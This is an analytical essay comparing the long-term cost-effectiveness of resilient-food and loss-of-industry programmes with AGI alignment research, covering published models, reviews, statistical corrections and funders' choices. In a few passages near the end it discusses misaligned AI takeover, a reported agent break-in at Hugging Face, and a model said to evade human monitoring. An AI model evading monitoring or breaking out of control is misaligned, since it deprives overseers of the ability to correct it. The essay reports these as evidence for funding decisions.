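| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.006–2% | 0.02–1.5% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a war | 1–90% | 5–10% |
| Share of that loss averted | 3–90% | 10–50% |
| Yearly chance of a 10 percent food shortfall | 1–8% | 0.5–1.5% |
| Long-term potential lost in a shortfall | 0.03–40% | 0.001–0.1% |
| Share of that loss averted | 2–70% | 10–70% |

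The inputs that Denkenberger and Sandberg chose are lognormal, except for the chance of nuclear war. For the survey inputs, each run uses one of the eight answers, picked at random.

The versions differ most on the smaller shocks. On average, survey respondents estimated that a 10 percent shortfall would reduce humanity's long-term potential by 13 percent. Sandberg's average was 0.03 percent, more than 400 times lower. The smaller shocks therefore account for about half of the programme's value in the survey version but only about 1 percent in Sandberg's.

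The yearly chance of war is the only input for which the authors combine a prior with evidence. The survey version starts from an earlier study of how false alarms could lead to war, whose 90 percent range was 0.02 to 7 percent a year. Updating on the 47 years since 1975 without such a war lowered the mean from about 2 percent to about 0.8 percent. Sandberg's mean of 0.7 percent comes from 77 years without nuclear war and a prior that assumes as little as possible. A prior that gives every probability equal weight would yield 1.3 percent from the same record, so the choice of prior matters even for this input. Neither version has a prior for how good programmes of this kind tend to be.

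### The AGI safety half

The other half comes from the Oxford Prioritisation Project, which built on the method of Cotton-Barratt and Dewey. Denkenberger and his co-authors considered it the only credible public model of its kind. With their average inputs it works like this:

1. The chance that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects is about 5 percent. Two thirds of the weight goes to a two-step estimate, in which the total risk of such a disaster over the next century is 16 percent and AI accounts for 26 percent of it. The other third goes to a direct estimate of 8 percent.
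2. Doubling all the work on AGI safety would avert 3 percent of the bad outcomes. If the field would otherwise have 500 researchers, the average contribution of 500 more is 0.006 percent each.
3. The first extra researcher contributes about 1.4 times that average. This follows from logarithmic returns, under which every doubling of effort achieves the same amount.
4. Each person who joins now raises the eventual number of researchers by 2.3, because some newcomers attract others.
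5. A researcher's whole career costs $6 million.

Multiplying the first four steps gives about one part in 100,000 of humanity's long-term potential per researcher. Dividing by the cost gives about 0.017 percent for every $100 million.

The paper describes its AGI safety figure as the value of a dollar after the field has spent $3 billion, or 500 careers at $6 million each. It calls $3 billion conservative because donors had already pledged over $1 billion. But one source cited for the pledges is a news report of Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, much of which presumably went to building AI rather than making it safe. If the field grew to only 250 researchers and doubling it still averted 3 percent of the bad outcomes, an extra researcher would be worth twice as much.

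### The results and what "confidence" means

The next table converts the authors' results to the share of humanity's potential saved per $100 million.

| Programme | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient foods, survey version | 0.02% | 20% | 1,000 |
| Resilient foods, Sandberg's version | 0.3% | 8% | about 30 |
| AGI safety | 0.0002% | 0.1% | 500 |

The paper compares the value of spending on AGI safety with that of the next, average and last dollar in a resilient foods programme of about $100 million. It again assumes logarithmic returns, so the next dollar is worth many times as much as the last.

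| Dollar spent on resilient foods | Lead in mean value, survey version | Confidence | Lead in mean value, Sandberg's version | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 millionth | 6 times | 84% | 3 or 4 times (the paper gives both) | 93% |
| The average | 20 times | 92% | 10 times | 97% |
| The next | 400 times | 98% | 100 times | 99% |

These figures are from the journal article by Denkenberger and colleagues and also appear in its abstract. The preprint's abstract gives slightly higher figures, 86 and 99 percent for the survey version and 95 and 99 percent for Sandberg's.

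"Confidence" here means the share of simulation runs in which a dollar for resilient foods does more good than a dollar for AGI safety. At 84 percent confidence, resilient foods did better in about 27,000 of the 32,000 runs. The percentage reflects uncertainty about the inputs, but not the possibility that the formulas or the input ranges are wrong.

Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty about the model, and about whether anyone can predict effects on the far future at all, is very large and significantly reduces their overall confidence. They don't say by how much. For example, suppose a donor thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the model is too flawed to be informative, and in that case would call the comparison a coin flip. The donor's confidence would fall from 84 to about 74 percent, and from 98 to about 84 percent. ALLFED's summary of the paper gives the confidence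 as "at least 84%", which is the lower of the two results for the last dollar. Confidence could be lower than that once a reader allows for errors in the model.

One flaw they describe is that the model treats nuclear war and AI catastrophe as independent, although a nuclear war could delay or prevent AGI. They also leave out the possibility that either programme does net harm, because they see no reason why one would be more likely to do so than the other.

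### Checking the width of the ranges

If the survey version's five inputs for nuclear war were independent and lognormal, the top of their product's 90 percent range would be about 5,700 times the bottom, and its mean would be about 30 times its median. The yearly chance of war would account for about 45 percent of the variance of the product's logarithm, and the cost for only 5 percent.

The published range is 1,000-fold, which is about as wide as the inputs imply. The inputs for the smaller shocks alone would give a range of about 6,900-fold, but adding the two kinds of catastrophe together narrows it to roughly 1,300-fold, because the total is low only when both parts are low.

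For Sandberg's version, the same check on the nuclear-war inputs gives a range of about 230-fold, compared with the published 30-fold. Without the uncertainty about the yearly chance of war, the range is 27-fold. The model averages results over many future years, each with its own updated chance of war, which may have removed most of that uncertainty from the published range. Using the wider range would have a modest effect on the confidence figures, since most of the uncertainty in Sandberg's comparison comes from the AGI safety half.

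The means are harder to reconcile. Lognormal distributions fitted to the two food ranges have means of about 5.7 and 2.5 percent per $100 million. Dividing these by the published leads of 20 and 10 implies a mean for AGI safety of about 0.3 percent, nearly three times the top of its own 90 percent range. A mean can be that high only if a few extreme runs account for most of it. One possible cause is that the model divides by the number of researchers. A normal distribution with a 90 percent range of 90 to 1,000 researchers extends to zero, and a run with very few researchers makes each one look enormously valuable. Without such runs, the lead of resilient foods on the average dollar would be roughly ten times larger. The authors regard the probabilities as more robust than the ratios of means because the ratios depend so much on the spread.

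### How many inputs have to be wrong

To test the result, the authors set the most important inputs to the ends of their ranges unfavourable to resilient foods until AGI safety had the higher mean. The survey version needed three changes: a lower chance of nuclear war, less long-term damage from a 10 percent shortfall, and a smaller reduction in the damage from nuclear war. Sandberg's version needed those three plus a higher cost and a shorter useful life. They conclude that, within the model's assumptions, the case for funding resilient foods now is robust.

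This test covers the next dollar, for which resilient foods lead by 100 to 400 times. Their lead for the last dollar is much smaller. In Sandberg's version, lowering the yearly chance of war from about 0.5 percent to the test's 0.018 percent cuts the value of resilient foods about 28-fold, enough by itself to reverse a lead of 3 or 4 times. In the survey version, two changes, one for each kind of catastrophe, would be enough. The test also varies only the food inputs. A higher chance of an AI catastrophe, or a larger share averted by doubling the safety work, would help the case for AGI safety even without the pessimistic assumptions about food.

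### Losing electricity and industry

The 2021 paper applies the same method to catastrophes that would stop industry, such as an extreme solar storm, a cyberattack on many power grids or a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse can disable electronics across a continent. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate the cost of a plan to keep people fed and informed while engineers restored the grid. About $5 million would buy 10 large shortwave stations and 4,000 small receivers with backup power. The rest of the money would pay for government planning and for tested instructions for tasks such as treating water, making hand tools and converting cars for animals to pull.

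The first model used inputs from Denkenberger and a poll at an effective altruism conference, and the second used inputs from Sandberg. According to the poll, spending about $30 million on the plan would avert 40 percent of the long-term damage from a near-total loss of industry. Sandberg's estimate was 3 percent. The average cost-effectiveness in the two models differs by about two and a half orders of magnitude.

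| Dollar spent on the plan | Mean value ÷ that of AGI safety, first model | Confidence | Mean value ÷ that of AGI safety, Sandberg's model | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last (30 or 50 millionth) | 20 | 88% | 0.05 | 50% |
| The average | 100 | 95% | 0.2 | 76% |
| The next | 5,000 | over 99% | 20 | 99% |

ALLFED's summary of Denkenberger and colleagues gives a range of 50 to 88 percent for "spending an average of $40 million". In the paper, those figures are for the last dollar, and the figures for the average dollar are 76 and 95 percent.

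In Sandberg's model, the average dollar spent on the plan beats AGI safety in 76 percent of runs, but its mean value is only a fifth as high. AGI safety has the higher mean because its distribution is wider, as the alignment programme's was in the invented example. How often one option beats another is therefore a poor guide for a donor who maximises expected value.

The finding for the next dollar could be reversed only by setting four inputs to their pessimistic ends in Sandberg's model and seven in the other. In Sandberg's model, AGI safety already has the higher mean for the last and the average dollar with no changes to the inputs. The paper concludes that a significant amount should go to this plan now, but that AGI safety is more important overall and should receive more money in total. Like the 2022 paper, this one compares the simulated values directly, without shrinking either estimate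 toward a prior for programmes in general or correcting for selection.

### The public reviews

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, chose the 2022 paper by Denkenberger and colleagues as its first project. The three reviewers were Alex Bates, the cost-effectiveness analyst who resampled the estimates of AI risk; Anca Hanea, who studies how to combine expert judgements at the University of Melbourne; and Scott Janzwood, a political scientist (david_reinstein, 2023, *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*). Bates gave the paper an overall rating of 40 out of 100, Hanea gave it 80 and Janzwood gave it 65. Janzwood disclosed that Sandberg was a friend and former colleague.

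Bates thought the question extremely important but considered it premature to move money from AI risk to resilient foods on the basis of this paper alone. He objected first to comparing resilient foods with AGI safety instead of with doing nothing. If the AGI estimate is poor, a mediocre programme can look excellent beside it, and if both programmes do harm, the less harmful one looks better. Doing nothing might also turn out better than it sounds. Under the paper's assumptions, people too poor to buy ordinary food in a shortage could afford resilient food. If so, resilient food would be cheaper to produce, and a company might develop it for profit without any donation.

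In *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods"*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2023) replied that they chose AGI safety because many people consider it the greatest risk to humanity's survival. They wanted to attract new money to resilient foods, not to divert it from AGI safety. That makes the choice of benchmark understandable, but it doesn't address the objection that the comparison doesn't show whether either programme is worth funding.

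Bates's second objection was to the cost. He found it absurd on its face that about $86 million could avert around 40 percent of the impact of a nuclear war, and noted that supply chains would have to survive the war for the plan to work. The authors agreed that the cost was probably too low and said they had since raised their estimate. A higher cost reduces the value of the average and last dollars much more than that of the next dollar, because under logarithmic returns most of the benefit comes from the earliest spending. If the programme cost $1 billion and achieved the same result, the average dollar in the survey version would be worth 2 times as much as a dollar for AGI safety, down from 20 times, and the last dollar would be worth less than half as much. The next dollar would still be worth about 270 times as much, down from 400.

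The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns, which Bates criticised the authors for not testing. If the money buys an invention that either exists or doesn't, spending achieves nothing until the programme has the full sum. The authors replied that early research is cheap and raises the chance of success, for instance by identifying which foods are worth pursuing. That is plausible for a field that had received under $1 million. But if every dollar up to $100 million were worth the same, the next dollar's lead would equal the average dollar's, which is 10 or 20 times rather than 100 or 400.

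Bates also objected that four of the survey's eight respondents were affiliated with ALLFED, and suggested repeating the analysis without them. The authors had already warned that such respondents would probably overstate both the damage from nuclear war and the benefit of resilient foods. Bates pointed out that the lowest of eight answers is about the 13th percentile of the sample, although the paper's table presents it as the 5th, and that Sandberg's version is in effect another survey with one respondent. He therefore gave little weight to the agreement between the two versions. The authors answered that Sandberg had not seen the other version's inputs, but conceded that researchers in such a small field may all have anchored on the same few early estimates.

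The low number of respondents also undermines the test of how many inputs must be wrong. Bates noted that the authors let each input move only to the end of its stated range, so the test depends on their judgement of the pessimistic ends. If one range is much too narrow, a single input might reverse the result. Hanea was also concerned that the authors had not tested the model's structure. The authors replied that an earlier version had counted only the collapse of civilisation without recovery, and that the current one includes more ways for a catastrophe to affect the future.

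Bates also warned that the probability of one programme beating another can favour poor options with high uncertainty. He suggested SUCRA, a method from medical statistics that scores each option by its whole distribution of ranks, though he didn't expect it to reverse the result. With only two options, a SUCRA score equals the probability of being the better one, so it would also have been 84 percent. It would give different information only if the comparison included a third option, such as doing nothing.

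He also criticised the authors for not discounting future costs and benefits, and thought that doing so could reverse the conclusion. They agreed that this would be valuable future work. It isn't obvious which programme discounting would favour, because it would reduce the value of both, and the model includes AI risk over a century but the benefits of food research mostly over the next few decades.

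Janzwood's main concern was that policymakers unfamiliar with the method might think the 84 percent came from repeated experiments, so he suggested adding verbal labels such as "high confidence", as the UN's climate panel does. A label would make the figure easier to understand but could hide how much it depends on eight survey answers.

### Other estimates on the same scale

In their response to the Unjournal, the authors quote an estimate that the last dollar spent by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, reduces the risk of losing humanity's future at a rate of $200 trillion per world saved, or 0.00005 percent per $100 million. They estimate that resilient foods are about 10,000 times as cost-effective, which agrees with the middle of the survey version's range. The 90 percent range for AGI safety in their model runs from 4 to 2,000 times the cost-effectiveness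 of the funder's last dollar. Either Open Philanthropy was missing much better opportunities in both fields, or both halves of the model are too optimistic.

Marie Buhl's estimate for pilots of rapid food production, from *speedrun demonstrate the ability to rapidly scale food*, can be put on this scale too. Her central figure is about 0.004 percent per $100 million. That is close to the middle of the 2022 paper's range for AGI safety and about 160 times below the middle of its survey version for resilient foods. Even the optimistic end of her 70 percent interval is slightly below that survey figure. She was rating one project rather than a whole programme, and she describes the work as an example of what junior generalists can do in a short time. Still, her central estimate, made by an outsider, shows none of the advantage over AGI safety that the resilient-food researchers had found.

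Rethink Priorities, the organisation Buhl worked for, released a broader cross-cause model in 2023. It uses simulation to compare projects in global health, animal welfare and extinction risk reduction by the healthy years of life they produce. For projects against extinction risk, users set the chance that the work has no effect and the chance that it makes things worse, both of which the 2022 paper leaves out. These settings lower the mean of a speculative project, but they work like a sequence thinker's fixed discounts rather than a prior.

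A model of resilience against AI itself would again have to rely on opinion for the share of harm averted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, plans for responding to AI-assisted cyberattacks and media literacy programmes. It describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested, and finds little concrete evidence of how well most of them work in an AI context.

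Estimates for alignment research have changed a lot since 2022. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (October 2026) models how safety research changes the probability of an AI catastrophe. It starts from a probability of 75 percent, taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that a 12-month pause would lower this to 40 percent. This assumption determines how productive safety research is in the model. The 75 percent applies to a period in which AI advances at full speed, so it should be higher than an unconditional estimate. The paper also reports results for starting probabilities of 10 and 5 percent, in line with surveys of experts.

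In that model, scaling the starting probability changes the level of risk but not the comparisons between ways of allocating safety work. It would change a comparison with resilience spending. If the chance of an AI catastrophe in the 2022 paper were 50 percent instead of about 5, and nothing else changed, AGI safety would be worth ten times as much. In the survey version, resilience spending would then go from 6 times as cost-effective as AGI safety to 0.6 times at the 100 millionth dollar, and from 400 times to 40 times at the next dollar.

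## How the corrections change the comparison between resilience and alignment

The published models leave both estimates uncorrected, so they don't show how shrinkage would change the ranking. The invented example is more useful here because its numbers are easy to vary. Its estimates are 1,000 for alignment and 30 for resilience, and the prior for both has a median of 1 and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. After shrinkage, resilience has the higher median because the noise in its estimate is half an order of magnitude, compared with two for alignment. Someone who thinks resilience estimates are just as noisy as alignment estimates would rank alignment first.

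### Equal noise, separate or shared

Give both estimates noise of two orders of magnitude, with independent errors. The correction then works like this:

1. On the logarithmic scale the estimates are 3 and 1.48. The gap is 1.52, which is 33-fold.
2. Each estimate gets a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 2²), or 0.2.
3. The corrected values are 0.6 and 0.3, so the medians are about 4 and 2.
4. The gap has shrunk to 0.2 × 1.52, or 0.3, which is twofold.

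Alignment still ranks first by the median, and also by the mean because the two posteriors are equally wide. But the donor can be only about 60 percent sure that alignment is the better programme.

The two estimates might instead share most of their error, for example because both analysts used the same figure for the value of the long-run future, which could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Each estimate would still have total noise of two orders of magnitude, but only half an order would be specific to that estimate.

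1. Subtract one estimate from the other on the logarithmic scale. The shared error cancels, and the gap of 1.52 contains only the two separate errors.
2. Under the prior, the difference between the two true values has a variance of 1 + 1, or 2. The difference between the two separate errors has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.5.
3. The gap therefore gets a weight of 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5), or 0.8.
4. The corrected gap is 0.8 × 1.52, or 1.22, which is about 16-fold.

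The chance that alignment is the better programme is now 97 percent. The same arithmetic applies to the cases in between. When both estimates have equal separate noise, the amount of shared error does not change the gap.

| Separate noise in each estimate, in orders of magnitude | Corrected gap | Chance that alignment is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16-fold | 97% |
| 1 | 6-fold | 78% |
| 1.5 | 3-fold | 65% |
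| 2 | 2-fold | 60% |

Shared error still affects how much good the donor should expect. In the 16-fold case, the corrected medians are about 7 for alignment and 0.4 for resilience. When two high estimates depend on the same doubtful figure, they are mostly evidence that the figure is too high. A donor who must choose between the two programmes can ignore shared error, but it matters if the donor could give to the health charity instead.

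The calculation also assumes that the two programmes' true values are uncorrelated under the prior. Both programmes are worth more if the long-run future is very valuable, so a donor might expect their values to be correlated. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 16-fold gap to about 10-fold.

In this example, the corrections reverse the order only if the alignment estimate has more separate noise than the resilience estimate. If the resilience estimate has half an order of magnitude of separate noise and the two estimates share no error, resilience has the higher median once alignment's separate noise exceeds about 1.2 orders. If both estimates also have one order of shared error, that threshold rises to about 1.9 orders.

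Health economists face the same problem. *Economic Evaluation Results Are Substantially Affected by Parameter Input Correlation* compares versions of a simple health model with no, partial and perfect correlation between the inputs, and notes that analysts often overlook such correlation. A donor who reads two cost-effectiveness reports therefore probably has to work out from the inputs which errors the reports share.

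### What is uncertain only for alignment

Three uncertainties affect the alignment estimate and leave the resilience estimate largely alone.

The comparison depends partly on the probability of a misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with aims of their own take control from people. In an informal exercise on an online forum, a researcher collected comparison groups, such as large animals after humans arrived, earlier inventions that looked threatening, and defective products. Depending on how the researcher combined them, the prior for AI causing human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a difference of about 1,700-fold. A takeover need not cause extinction, so the prior for takeover should be higher.

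Starting from ignorance does not settle the figure either, because assumptions that could each be called neutral give different probabilities. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and disaster. He argues that someone with no opinion about the layers should give disaster a higher probability than they might first suppose, because the layers depend on each other. For illustration, if four independent layers each have an even chance of failing, the chance of disaster is about 6 percent. If five outcomes are instead treated as equally likely (rescue at each of the four layers, or no rescue), it is 20 percent.

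These estimates may also suffer from the optimizer's curse, because people worry most about the risks that scored highest among many candidates. titotal (2026) applies a model of the curse to them in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, while disclaiming expertise in the subject. Very rough estimates could be overstated that much. If someone picked the highest of thirty estimates for equally good options, noise of about 2.3 orders of magnitude would typically produce a 50,000-fold overstatement.

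Another uncertainty is whether the research works, which nobody can observe directly until developers have built the systems it is meant for. The last is whether developers would use it. In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, Dickens (2026) is pessimistic, arguing that research on making AI more capable gets about 100 times as much investment as alignment, that companies often retract their safety commitments, and that the chance of human extinction on the present path is at least 25 percent.

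His pessimism both strengthens and weakens the case for alignment research, because careless developers make a takeover more likely but are also less likely to adopt the research. Suppose a careless world and a careful world are equally likely. In the careless world, the chance of takeover is 30 percent and the chance of adoption is 10 percent. In the careful world, they are 2 percent and 90 percent. Multiplying the average takeover risk (16 percent) by the average chance of adoption (50 percent) gives 8 percent. Multiplying within each world and then averaging gives 2.4 percent, so an analyst who treats the two inputs as independent overstates the programme's value more than threefold.

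### What is uncertain only for resilience

The chance of the catastrophe is the part of the estimate with the most data, at least for smaller versions of it. Denkenberger and colleagues describe a 2013 sniper attack on a Californian electrical substation that knocked out 17 transformers. Repairs and improvements took about a month and cost roughly $100 million. An analyst can use such cases to estimate how a coordinated attack would go, but not how likely one is.

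Experiments could partly test whether the protection works. Denkenberger and colleagues say that many of their proposals for a world without industry are still theoretical and need such experiments. They chose these cheap plans partly because surer protection is expensive. Hardening the American grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost around $20 billion, and doing the same worldwide would cost around $100 billion. Their plan would cost some $30 million or $40 million, but it is less certain to work.

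Resilience may help less against a hostile AI that improves itself quickly. An AI system that could do every human task could also reprogram itself, and each improvement might make the next one easier. Cyberdefences and pathogen detection might hold against a system slightly beyond today's but fail against one that had improved a hundred times over. Suppose a programme averts a tenth of the harm when AI improves slowly and none when it improves quickly. It averts 8 percent of the harm on average if the donor gives the quick case a 20 percent chance, and 2 percent if the donor gives it an 80 percent chance.

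Some resilience work could still help in the quick case. Denkenberger and colleagues mention that people might deliberately shut down the world's electricity to stop a rogue AGI. A tested plan for feeding everyone without industry would make the shutdown less deadly, though people would have to shut off the power before the AGI could prevent them.

Zaremba, who runs the OpenAI Foundation's resilience work, thinks resilience is needed even if alignment goes well. *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) quotes him as saying "There is no way to align fire". His comparison works well for lost jobs and misuse by criminals, but badly for a takeover, because an AI attempting one would look for ways around our defenses and fire does not.

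The last uncertainty is whether avoiding a collapse changes the long-run future. Denkenberger and colleagues think losing industry is unlikely to kill everyone directly, but they argue that civilisation might not recover, because the easily reached fossil fuels are gone, the climate may be less stable than in the past 10,000 years, and survivors might lose essential knowledge. They also suggest that the trauma could make later disasters such as global totalitarianism more likely. But they expect a collapse to delay AGI by a long time, which could give people longer to prepare for it. The direction of some of these effects is unclear.

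An error in the assumed arrival date of advanced AI can move the estimates for resilience and alignment in opposite directions. If AI arrives sooner than the analyst assumed, a food resilience programme has fewer useful years, while alignment research that is ready in time becomes more valuable. Such errors add more uncertainty about the difference between the two estimates than independent errors of the same size do.

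### Does shrinkage favour resilience?

The case for a small correction to resilience estimates starts with the parts people can test. Engineers can switch on a shortwave transmitter, and growers can measure a yield. The same preparation also helps in several disasters, since a plan for living without electricity would be useful after a solar storm, a high-altitude nuclear explosion, a cyberattack or a severe pandemic. If an analyst is wrong about one of these, the others still count. When the estimates for four equally important disasters each have independent noise of one order of magnitude, their total has noise of only about two thirds of an order. On this view, half an order is a fair guess for the noise in the whole resilience estimate, and the correction should barely change that estimate.

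The opposing argument is that the donor's estimate also covers untested parts. If the donor counts future generations, nearly all of the programme's value depends on whether avoiding a collapse leads to a better long-run future, which nobody has tested. Resilience then loses its lead, when the two are compared by median, if this step adds more than about 1.1 orders of magnitude of noise to the original half order. In the resilient-foods model, the survey respondents and Sandberg differed more than 400-fold on how much of humanity's potential a 10 percent food shortfall would destroy. If both figures are equally noisy readings of the same quantity, the gap suggests noise of nearly two orders. Two readings are a poor sample, but they give little support for noise as low as half an order.

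For grants that donors justify by the distant future, the opposing case is stronger. It does not apply to a donor who counts only people alive now, because for that donor feeding people through a disaster is itself the benefit. Denkenberger and colleagues concluded that both their industry plan and AGI safety deserved more money even if only people alive now count.

For a donor who ranks by the mean, a more precise resilience estimate is not enough to put resilience ahead. The alignment programme's corrected mean is 33, so it would still beat a resilience programme known to be worth exactly 30. Resilience has the higher mean only if the prior is narrower or the noise in the alignment estimate exceeds about 2.5 orders of magnitude.

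### A prior for each side

The donor has used one prior for both programmes, although they may belong to different reference classes. Lowering the prior's median tenfold divides the alignment programme's corrected value by about six, but the resilience programme's by only 1.6. The choice of reference class for alignment therefore deserves most of the donor's attention.

A sceptic might compare alignment research with other attempts to solve a problem before the technology exists, while an optimist might compare it with safety engineering, which has often succeeded. Dickens objects to the optimistic comparison because current AI development lacks the rigour and resources of projects like the Apollo programme. Researchers have measured the good done per dollar for too few efforts in either class.

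For resilience, Zaremba compares AI with fire and electricity, which societies eventually made much safer with building codes, fire departments, insulated wires and circuit breakers. This suggests that protection can work, but both are technologies that societies survived. Making them safer also took millennia for fire and decades for electricity, and Zaremba himself considers speed the critical difference with AI. People could learn from many small fires, so a prior based on them is less informative about a danger that might allow only one attempt.

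### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 changes

Evidence should change a donor's belief only to the extent that it is more likely under one hypothesis than another. Suppose a donor gives takeover a 5 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 19. If an incident is three times as likely in worlds heading for a takeover as in other worlds, the odds become 3 to 19, or about 14 percent. If it is equally likely in both, the chance stays at 5 percent.

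Break-ins such as the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 probably fall between these cases. Companies that run very large numbers of agents in security tests would have some break-outs even if the long-term danger were small. But according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the agents coordinated the Hugging Face hack over several days, which is harder to dismiss as an isolated error. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, can sometimes evade human monitoring. This should raise the donor's estimate of the chance that monitoring methods will fail, and it makes research on better methods more useful, though it isn't evidence that such research will succeed.

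*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a forecasting exercise in which superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, still disagreed with the AI safety community about AI risk after discussing it at length, even though the two groups agreed on many other predictions. If both sides expected roughly the same events this decade, seeing those events happen will not settle their disagreement.

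The same incident can also raise the corrected mean for the resilience programme more than the mean for the alignment programme. Suppose the resilience programme is a cyberdefence project, rather than a food programme for a nuclear winter, which the break-ins would not affect. If the analyst triples both estimates after the break-ins and the noise stays the same, the corrected mean for alignment rises from 33 to about 41, but the mean for resilience rises from 26 to about 62, because the donor gives the resilience estimate four times the weight.

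Measured progress on alignment would matter more to the donor than further alarming incidents, because it could reduce the noise in the alignment estimate. Cutting that noise from two orders of magnitude to one and a half would raise the corrected mean from 33 to about 52, even if the estimate itself stayed the same. But much of the news about alignment is about funding. Business Today reports that grants from the Alignment Project, which OpenAI helped to fund in February 2026, typically run from £50,000 to £1 million per project. The grants fund research, and any results that would narrow the estimate will come later.

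Defensive programmes have the same limitation. In May 2026 OpenAI began giving vetted developers and American government partners access to a specialised biology model. It argued in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that institutions defending against biological threats need tools as powerful as the new capabilities. This makes better defences more plausible but doesn't show how much harm they avert. SecureBio's target of a three-day turnaround is more informative, though it covers only one step in the defence.

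The amount being spent on alignment is evidence about the value of the next dollar. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grant-makers, lists gifts of roughly $550 million in 2025 and projects about $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one fund gives through another. If returns are logarithmic and other spending grew at the same rate, the next dollar in 2026 does about a third as much good as one did in 2025. An alignment estimate of 1,000 based on 2025 spending should then fall to a little over 300, and its corrected mean from 33 to about 27, almost level with the resilience programme's 26. The growth may also have made organisations better at using money, which would offset part of the fall.

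### What the large funders do and why

The largest funder in the bulletin is Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It reports these commitments:

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and building up the field | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion | over $150 million so far |

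The AI column has stayed about five to seven times as large as the biosecurity column, while both have grown at least fivefold. Technical research is only part of the AI column. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made over $150 million in grants in 2025.

Coefficient Giving has two main reasons for hurrying. It thinks AI may transform society within a few years, judging by the progress of AI models, their use in programming and AI companies' revenue growth. It also expects more donors to enter the field, and thinks organisations that expand now will be able to use that money well. The head of this grant-making is uncertain about the dates and thinks most of the work is worth doing even if AI takes longer. One team plans for an early arrival, and the others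 plan for several possible dates. The biggest alignment grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

None of these reasons gives an estimate of good per dollar, and such an estimate might not be the right guide for this funder anyway. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is its main constraint. Its staff make the same point in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which explains that they closed an open call for proposals to spend more time finding founders for projects nobody had proposed. A funder in that position should rank grants by good per hour of staff time, which favours large grants to organisations it already trusts. A small donor is limited by money instead, so the best grants for this funder may not be the best for the donor.

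The OpenAI Foundation chose a mixture of resilience and alignment. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, and that the Foundation now considers alignment "only one part of the puzzle". In June 2026 the Foundation was finalising over $130 million in resilience grants, and it expects to spend a combined $25 billion on AI resilience and curing diseases in the years ahead. It had said in March that its biosecurity work should cover natural outbreaks as well as AI-enabled ones, which is the argument that resilience helps against several kinds of disaster. The Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Heath observes that the word "resilience" implies that AI's advance is inevitable and that society has to withstand it, a view that suits a company selling AI.

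Some funders prefer a third option, slowing AI down. Jaan Tallinn, whose money supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund, lists speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI among his priorities, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. If slowing AI down is the best use of money, a comparison of only alignment and resilience leaves it out.

### The choice by cluster thinking

The table below shows how a cluster thinker could lay out the choice, using three invented sets of weights. One gives every perspective equal weight, one is for a donor who distrusts forecasts about AI, and one is for a donor who expects advanced AI within a few years.

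| Perspective | Favours | Equal weights | Distrusts AI forecasts | Expects advanced AI soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected estimate, by the mean | Alignment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Donors can see results within a few years | Resilience | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Useful in several disasters | Resilience | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Few other donors | Resilience | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Little time left | Alignment | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Choices of the large funders | Alignment | 1 | 1 | 2 |
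| **Total, alignment to resilience** | | **3 to 3** | **3 to 7** | **7 to 4** |

With equal weights the result is a tie, so any small change would break it. Using the median in the first row makes it 4 to 2 for resilience. Coefficient Giving's main reason for its choices is that little time may be left, so the last two rows partly count the same argument twice, and merging them gives 3 to 2 for resilience. Counting Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as three separate votes gives 5 to 3 for alignment. However, these funders are not independent, since they work in one small field and Moskovitz and Tallinn have both put money into the same new fund, Lightcone Commons. A donor could add the published models, which favour resilience for the next dollar, but most of the researchers behind them work with ALLFED, so their weight should be small.

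The comparison also depends on the type of resilience programme. The row for few other donors applies to food after a nuclear winter, though a food programme does nothing about AI itself. The row is doubtful for cyberdefence, to which OpenAI has committed $1 billion, and without it the equal weights favour alignment by 3 to 2.

The weight on time has the largest effect. If every other row has a weight of 1, the grant goes to alignment when the weight on time is above 1 and to resilience when it is below 1. That weight depends on a forecast that will prove right or wrong in the next few years. A donor could hold the money until then, but if the forecast is right, it would be too late for an alignment grant to do any good.
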